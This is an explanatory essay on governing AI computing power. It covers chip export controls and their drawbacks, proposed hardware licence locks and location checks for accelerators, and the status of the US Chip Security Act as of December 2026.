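Gaming cards are much less practical for the largest training runs. Replacing 100,000 H100s would take 600,000 of Nvidia's top gaming card, and the cards alone would draw 270 megawatts instead of 70. Replacing 100,000 of the newer B200 accelerators would take about 1.4 million. A buyer could hardly collect that many without anyone noticing, and the cards would fail more often and need far more servers, cables and floor space. For now, access to accelerators matters a great deal for training frontier models, but much less for training models a few years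 behind them.

### Objections to controlling access

Sastry and colleagues themselves list algorithmic progress as a limit on what control of computing power can do, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computation. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match today's best models in about 27 months without buying another chip. If the developer's computing power also grew fourfold a year, it could match them in less than a year.

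The leaders use the better algorithms too, so restrictions can still help keep one country ahead of another. But that lead does not prevent others from training a model that can, say, help design a pathogen, because such a model costs less to train every year no matter who is ahead. Sastry and colleagues also warn that some narrow but dangerous models need little computing power.

Another objection is that the controls encourage China to build its own chip industry. Every accelerator that Nvidia can't sell there is a possible sale for Huawei, and the money pays for better designs. How much difference this makes is hard to know, since the Chinese government was already spending heavily on chips before 2022. The United States has tried to limit this effect by also controlling the machines that make chips. The Federal Register (2025) lists lithography machines that use wavelengths shorter than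 193 nanometres, which include all EUV machines, and the more precise of the older machines. ASML still expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China, according to Eastland, so China is evidently buying a lot of the machines it can still get. If China learns to make good accelerators in large numbers, foreign governments will lose most of their influence over who trains advanced models there.

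The controls also harm buyers with no connection to China. CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* quotes Matthias Hendrichs, who advises AI companies in Singapore and expects new projects by companies with Chinese links to face "delays of months". He also mentions telephone companies, research institutes and national AI projects that want to own their chips, and says lenders won't finance a data centre without knowing when its chips will arrive. Customers who rent from American cloud companies are less affected, so the rule also gives those companies business. This will make it harder to persuade other governments that the rule's only purpose is security. The Business Times' *US to curb Chinese access to AI chips* reports that China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion.

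Most of these drawbacks are smaller than those of restrictions built into chips. A research institute in Singapore that waits six months for a licence then gets a full-speed accelerator, whereas a scientist's capped chip never runs at full speed.

The most basic objection to export controls is that they restrict who can train advanced models without preventing training altogether. The January rule, for example, requires exporters to show that sales to China won't delay any American orders. This condition makes sense if the government wants American companies to have the most computing power, but not if it thinks training on this scale is too dangerous, because then it would have to limit its own companies as well.

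### Limits for every developer

The rules that apply to all developers have so far required information and precautions but haven't rationed chips. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to assess and reduce risks when a model's training passes 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Ansari points out that the rules in force rely on developers' own figures because no government has a technical way to check them independently.

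Researchers have proposed stricter arrangements, which differ mainly in who would still be able to train.

- Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of chips, and a system in which a risky training run could go ahead only with the consent of several parties. They also discuss a joint international project to develop advanced AI. They offer these as options to study, and the authors disagree among themselves about which would be desirable.
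- Haydn Belfield, one of those authors, has separately proposed an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants, and an agreement on chips modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Ansari. But he would combine these with a partnership led by the United States to build frontier AI, so some advanced training would continue.
- *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would give governments the means to pause training everywhere above a set amount of computation, using registries, caps and licences that the hardware enforces.

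Controlling accelerators is partly comparable to controlling enriched uranium, since both are hard to make and only a few plants can make them. But enriched uranium is dangerous and few businesses want it, whereas companies all over the world want accelerators for harmless work. An agency controlling accelerators would therefore have to supervise a much larger trade.

Capping factory output would be the simplest way to limit all developers, American and Chinese alike, because TSMC makes most of the world's accelerators in a small number of plants. Ansari cites a proposal to verify a shutdown of such plants by monitoring their electricity use, which should be much easier than finding individual chips. However, a cap would also raise prices for hospitals, universities and other users, and the richest AI companies would probably outbid them for the remaining chips. An agreement would therefore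 need rules for sharing out the chips as well as limiting their number.

All of this is far from current policy. The countries that control the supply of chips would have to give up an advantage, and China would have to accept inspections from countries that have spent four years trying to hold it back. Ansari argues that such controls are practical only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips, and that this period may be over by the time the necessary hardware is developed.

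A limit on new chips also wouldn't affect the millions of accelerators that companies already own. A government could inspect the data centres that hold them, but it couldn't stop an accelerator from running unless it had some control over the chip after the sale.

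## Licences, locks and location checks built into chips

A licence lock would give a government control over a chip's use, because the chip runs only while its owner has permission. A scientist with a licence could still write and run any program, which a chip limited to approved code would not allow. However, licence locks still lack working prototypes, according to Ansari. Location checks are cheaper and much closer to wide use, though they can't stop a chip from running.

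### How offline licensing works

Aarne, Fist and Withers, and separately Kulp and colleagues at RAND, proposed "offline licensing" in January 2024. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, Petrie (2024) worked out the simplest version that a manufacturer might add to existing accelerators. Each licence is a small file containing the chip's identification number, a licence number and the number of clock ticks the chip may run. The regulator signs the file with a secret key, and the chip's firmware holds the matching public key, which can check a signature but not create one.

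1. The owner sends the regulator the identification numbers of its chips. If the regulator approves, it signs licences for them.
2. When a chip starts, it checks that its firmware carries the manufacturer's signature.
3. The chip looks for a licence and checks the regulator's signature, that the licence names this chip, and that the licence number is higher than any it has used before.
4. It permanently records the licence number, so that nobody can use the licence again, and adds the permitted ticks to a counter.
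5. The counter falls as the chip runs. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence. Without one, it refuses to compute.

The chip needs no permanent connection to the regulator, so an owner could request licences by email and copy them to an isolated machine.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 ticks. An H100 ticks about 1.8 billion times a second, so the licence would last a little over six days. The chip's matrix units could do at most 5.4 × 10^20 FLOP in that time, so a company would need about 18,500 licences to reach the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A regulator could therefore limit the size of a training run by counting licences. But a company running a popular chatbot would also use many thousands of them, so the regulator could not tell from the count alone which company was training a model.

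*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* also proposes caps that halt a chip after a set number of FLOP. Such a cap would have to count FLOP across many chips to catch a large training run, because a single H100 at half speed would need about 640 years to do 10^25 FLOP.

Petrie's design counts clock ticks because every chip can do so and the aim is only to switch chips on or off. O'Gara and colleagues list other things a chip could count, such as multiply-adds, memory traffic or energy. They add that a chip without a licence could lose one capability and keep the rest. In principle, a gaming card could draw graphics at full speed for anyone but require a licence for its matrix units. Without a licence, gamers would lose DLSS, and developers could still train models slowly on the vector units.

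The RAND version would let an unlicensed chip run at 1% of its normal speed, according to Ansari. At that speed, 100,000 unlicensed H100s would do as much arithmetic as 1,000 licensed ones, about enough to train the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example in five months. A lock meant to prevent training should therefore stop the chip completely.

### What the chip needs

Petrie's design depends on a few security features, most of which manufacturers already use for other purposes:

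- The chip must refuse firmware without the manufacturer's signature, since an owner could otherwise load a version without the lock.
- It must have rollback protection, a counter that can only go up and that blocks firmware older than a set version.
- It must have memory that keeps its contents without power and that the owner can't alter, to hold the chip's identification number and the record of used licences.

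Rollback protection might have helped Nvidia in 2021, when it signed and released a driver that lacked much of its mining limiter. A manufacturer can block a faulty firmware version by raising the counter, but Petrie warns that owners who don't install the update could keep using the faulty version indefinitely.

The H100 already verifies its firmware, and at least one version also has rollback protection, according to Nvidia's product brief. Rollback protection needs secure memory, so Petrie infers that it has that too, and therefore all the essential features. But he doesn't know how much of that memory is free. He guesses that some chips may have only tens or hundreds of unused bits, each of which the chip can change only once.

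The number of spare bits on a chip could seriously limit licensing. Suppose a chip has 100 bits to spare and uses up one for each licence. Over a five-year life, each licence would have to last 18 days on average, so a regulator that stopped issuing licences might wait weeks for the chip to stop. An owner with a stockpile of licences could keep running the chip for longer. The chip also loses the unused part of a licence when it powers off, so a chip that restarted every week would use up its 100 bits in less than two years.

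Petrie offers a fallback for chips without enough secure memory. Each time the chip starts, it generates a random number, and the regulator signs a licence containing that number. An old licence won't contain the new number, so the chip needs no record of past licences. But the owner must contact the regulator each time the chip starts.

Petrie roughly estimated that a manufacturer could build a first version in three months and a sturdier version in six months, and begin using it within a year. He thought it would be simpler than the mining limiter, since the chip doesn't have to recognise a program. These are an outsider's guesses about firmware that Nvidia keeps secret. Intel already sells licences that unlock features of its processors, so the basic idea works with cooperative customers. Those customers have much less reason to break the lock than an AI developer whose training run depends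 on it.

### Three places to put the lock

Petrie's firmware design is the cheapest because it uses circuits the chip already has. Ansari compares this approach with two others that would need new hardware.

One of them, also by Petrie, spreads thousands of small lock circuits across the chip. Each controls a piece of logic that the chip needs, checks licences by itself, and shuts that piece down when its allowance runs out. The chip still wouldn't work if someone disabled a few locks. Each lock has about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 locks would need 400 million, equal to 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks 40,000 is too few once designers add protection against physical attacks. But even locks five times the size would add only 2.5% to the chip's transistor count.

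The other design is FlexHEG, short for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantee, by Petrie and colleagues. It puts a separate "guarantee processor" next to the AI chip, inside an enclosure that detects intrusion. This processor controls all instructions and data going in or out of the AI chip. It can count FLOP without counting the same work twice, enforce licences, and produce signed records of what the chip did. If somebody opens the enclosure, FlexHEG erases its secret keys and may permanently disable the chip. Its designers are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early ones to compromise on security.

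| Design | Cost | Maturity | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing firmware and counters | Lowest | The H100 has many of the parts | Nvidia made the counters for debugging, not to resist their owner |
| Many small lock circuits | Under 1% of chip area on paper | Needs research and development | Each lock is exposed, with no shared enclosure |
| FlexHEG | Extra processor and enclosure; effect on speed unknown | Needs research; strong physical security could take several years | One processor is a single point of failure |

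Ansari recommends existing counters for domestic regulation, where companies mostly cooperate, and the enclosed processor for checking treaties between rivals. This seems sensible because a government can fine a domestic company that tampers with its chips, while a treaty partner has to rely much more on the hardware.

Ansari reports that Aarne, Fist and Withers estimate leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop such mechanisms fully, and that enough of the new chips would be in use about 4 years after that. If development began in January 2027, locks would become widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035.

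### Tampering

Owners physically hold the chips, so a determined one will eventually get past some locks. Owners of Nvidia's CMP 170HX mining card, for example, recently restored much of the speed and memory that Nvidia had disabled. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100's existing protections do not defend the GPU itself against physical attack, because Nvidia designed them for cloud customers who share a machine.

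How much this matters depends on the opponent. Ansari expects ordinary companies to look for software flaws, which good firmware checks can largely prevent. Governments can take apart and alter individual chips, but doing this to thousands would be implausibly expensive even for them. A flaw secretly inserted during design or manufacture, or one that owners can exploit with software alone, would be more serious because it would affect every chip of that type.

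Ansari therefore suggests aiming for chips that show signs of tampering, instead of chips that nobody can alter. Inspectors wouldn't have to examine every chip. If an owner had altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips, checking 300 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip, provided inspectors could recognise the alterations. But inspectors would need the right to enter the building, and a software attack might leave no physical trace.

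### Chips already sold

A firmware lock, unlike new circuits, could be installed on accelerators already in data centres. Petrie suggests that governments require owners to install the update or, failing that, make it a condition for buying more chips. Nvidia could also refuse to honour the warranty on a chip without the update. Each chip could send a signed report of its firmware version to prove that the owner had complied.

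A company that wants to buy next year's accelerators would probably install the update, but buyers of smuggled chips would not, because the regulator would never license their chips. The update would therefore be least effective on the chips that American officials most want to control.

Unlocked chips would matter less over time if the compute used in the largest training runs kept growing fourfold a year. After four years, a developer with enough unlocked chips for today's largest run would have only 1/256 of the compute used in the largest run at that time. But the developer could still train a model like today's, and better algorithms would reduce the compute needed. Locks on new chips might therefore hold back more advanced models while doing little to stop developers from training models like today's.

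### Checking where a chip is

Location checks would be easier to introduce, because the chip only has to reply to a message. O'Gara and colleagues describe how this works. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip an unpredictable message. The chip signs it with its own secret key and sends it back. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took. Since no signal travels faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

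greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 200 km per millisecond through optical fibre, so if a signal takes 1 millisecond to go from the landmark to the chip and back, the chip is within about 100 km. It is probably closer, because cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign its reply. Radio signals travel at about 300 km per millisecond, so a regulator who suspected a private radio link would allow for up to 150 km.

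Export controls don't always need such precision. Singapore is about 2,000 km from the Chinese island of Hainan. A chip that responds to a landmark server in Singapore within 12 milliseconds is at most 1,800 km away, even if the signal travels at the speed of light, so it can't be on Hainan or the Chinese mainland. The check would have to be much more precise in northern Vietnam, near the Chinese border. O'Gara and colleagues suggest satellite links for such places.

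A slow reply reveals little about where a chip is. A reply that takes 50 milliseconds could come from a chip 5,000 km away by fibre or from one next door on a congested connection. If a regulator treated every slow reply as suspicious, it would wrongly flag some honest owners. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down the chip's location and make it harder to fool the system by interfering with one of them.

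Even a fast reply shows only that a device with the chip's secret key was near the landmark. If an owner copied the key to another device, the real chip could be anywhere. The reply also does not reveal who is using the chip or for what, so accelerators in Malaysia would pass every check even if a Chinese company were renting them.

If a smuggled chip did not respond to location checks, the regulator would know that it was missing but not where it was. In October 2026, according to El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026), the United States arrested a man accused of sending servers worth over $300 million to China with papers for Malaysia and Singapore. Regular checks might have revealed that the servers never started up where the papers said, but investigators would still have had to find them. Brass and Aarne, whose study Ansari cites, describe a stronger version that would act as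 a licence lock, because the chip stops working if nobody can verify its location.

Location checks would cost little. Brass and Aarne estimate less than $1 million over several years, using a few dozen landmarks. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher estimate from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank, of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. Even that is far less than the billions of dollars that Megaspeed alone spent on Nvidia chips. Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100s, using servers from Google's cloud.

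### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require location or inventory checks on exported AI chips. According to Asianet Newsable, chip makers would also have to report credible information about diverted chips, and the department would study further safeguards.

Companies could comply with the Act through inspections of their premises or sworn statements instead of signal delays, according to Infobae's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The signal-based option is the hardest to evade, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found in September that it was also the cheapest. The Act would not give anyone the power to switch off a diverted chip.

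On 4 December 2026, the Act was not yet law, and the defence bill due to include it still needed a final vote. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Act in March. By mid-November, the Senate's version of the defence bill included it, The Korea Times reports, but the version the House had passed contained no comparable provisions, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. On 3 December, the Act received the last approval needed to include it in the bill's final text, according to unnamed people cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

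Chip companies have opposed the Act. In July 2025 industry groups called its requirements "burdensome" and asked for a technical review before any legislation. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this." Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

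Judging by Nvidia's own software, tracking seems at least partly feasible. In December 2025 the company launched Fleet Intelligence, which lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. Martin (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, that Nvidia would require neoclouds outside the United States to use it. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The software estimates location partly from communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

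TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about as many as a leading developer uses for one training run. Nvidia also plans to inspect some customers' sites, but has not said what will happen to those who don't comply.

The association and Foster could both have a point. Software can already locate the chips of cooperative customers, but nobody has yet shown that it would work reliably on millions of chips, some of them in the hands of smugglers. O'Gara and colleagues list both scale and false alarms as open questions. The industry has a stronger case against the 2025 text's deadline of 180 days after enactment. Changing a chip's design usually takes two or three years, although the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thinks a system using existing features could be ready in six months.

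Foster wants to go further, and plans to introduce a bill in Congress next year that would require licences to operate advanced processors. The bill, which resembles Petrie's proposal, would also require each chip to verify its licence before going online.

### Who should be able to switch off a chip?

In 2025 Chinese authorities questioned the security of Nvidia's chips. Nvidia replied that they contained no kill switches or backdoors, and argued that chips should have neither. Mujtaba's *NVIDIA’s Latest Software Service Tracks GPU Location To Tackle Trafficking* reports that Nvidia repeated the assurance when it launched its location software. Location checks don't need a kill switch, but Transformer points out that both may lead foreign customers to distrust Nvidia's chips and buy from Huawei instead.

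A licence lock, however, is also a kill switch, because whoever issues the licences can decline to renew them. If an American agency issued them, it could shut down data centres in other countries, including some that serve hospitals or banks. Ansari notes that international nuclear inspectors have no comparable power over reactors, and doubts that engineering alone can make such control acceptable. Governments could also deny licences to political opponents, and large AI companies could lobby for rules that kept out smaller rivals.

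FlexHEG's designers suggest sharing the power to issue licences among several governments. This helps, but choosing how many must sign involves a trade-off. Suppose nine governments hold keys and each licence needs six signatures. A thief would have to steal six keys to forge a licence, but any four governments could shut down every chip by refusing to sign. If only two signatures were needed, it would take eight governments to shut down the chips, but any two could license whatever they liked.

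The length of a licence involves a similar trade-off. If licences lasted a day, a regulator could stop a dangerous training run quickly, but an attack on the licensing system could also shut down honest users' chips within a day. Two-month licences would leave time to repair the system, but a training run might finish before they expired.

The benefits could still be large. O'Gara and colleagues argue that reliable location checks would reduce the pressure to extend export controls to more countries. Buyers in Singapore and Malaysia now face long waits because some chips there may have gone to China. With location checks, these buyers could prove that theirs had not. Petrie hopes locks would let companies sell to customers the rules now exclude. Locks would also make stolen chips nearly worthless, and they could help rival governments trust each other to keep an agreement to limit training.

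Location checks on exported accelerators look worthwhile, since they cost little and give a government little new power to abuse. Licence locks are much harder to justify without an international agreement, because other countries would see them mainly as a tool of American pressure and would have good reason to develop chips without them.
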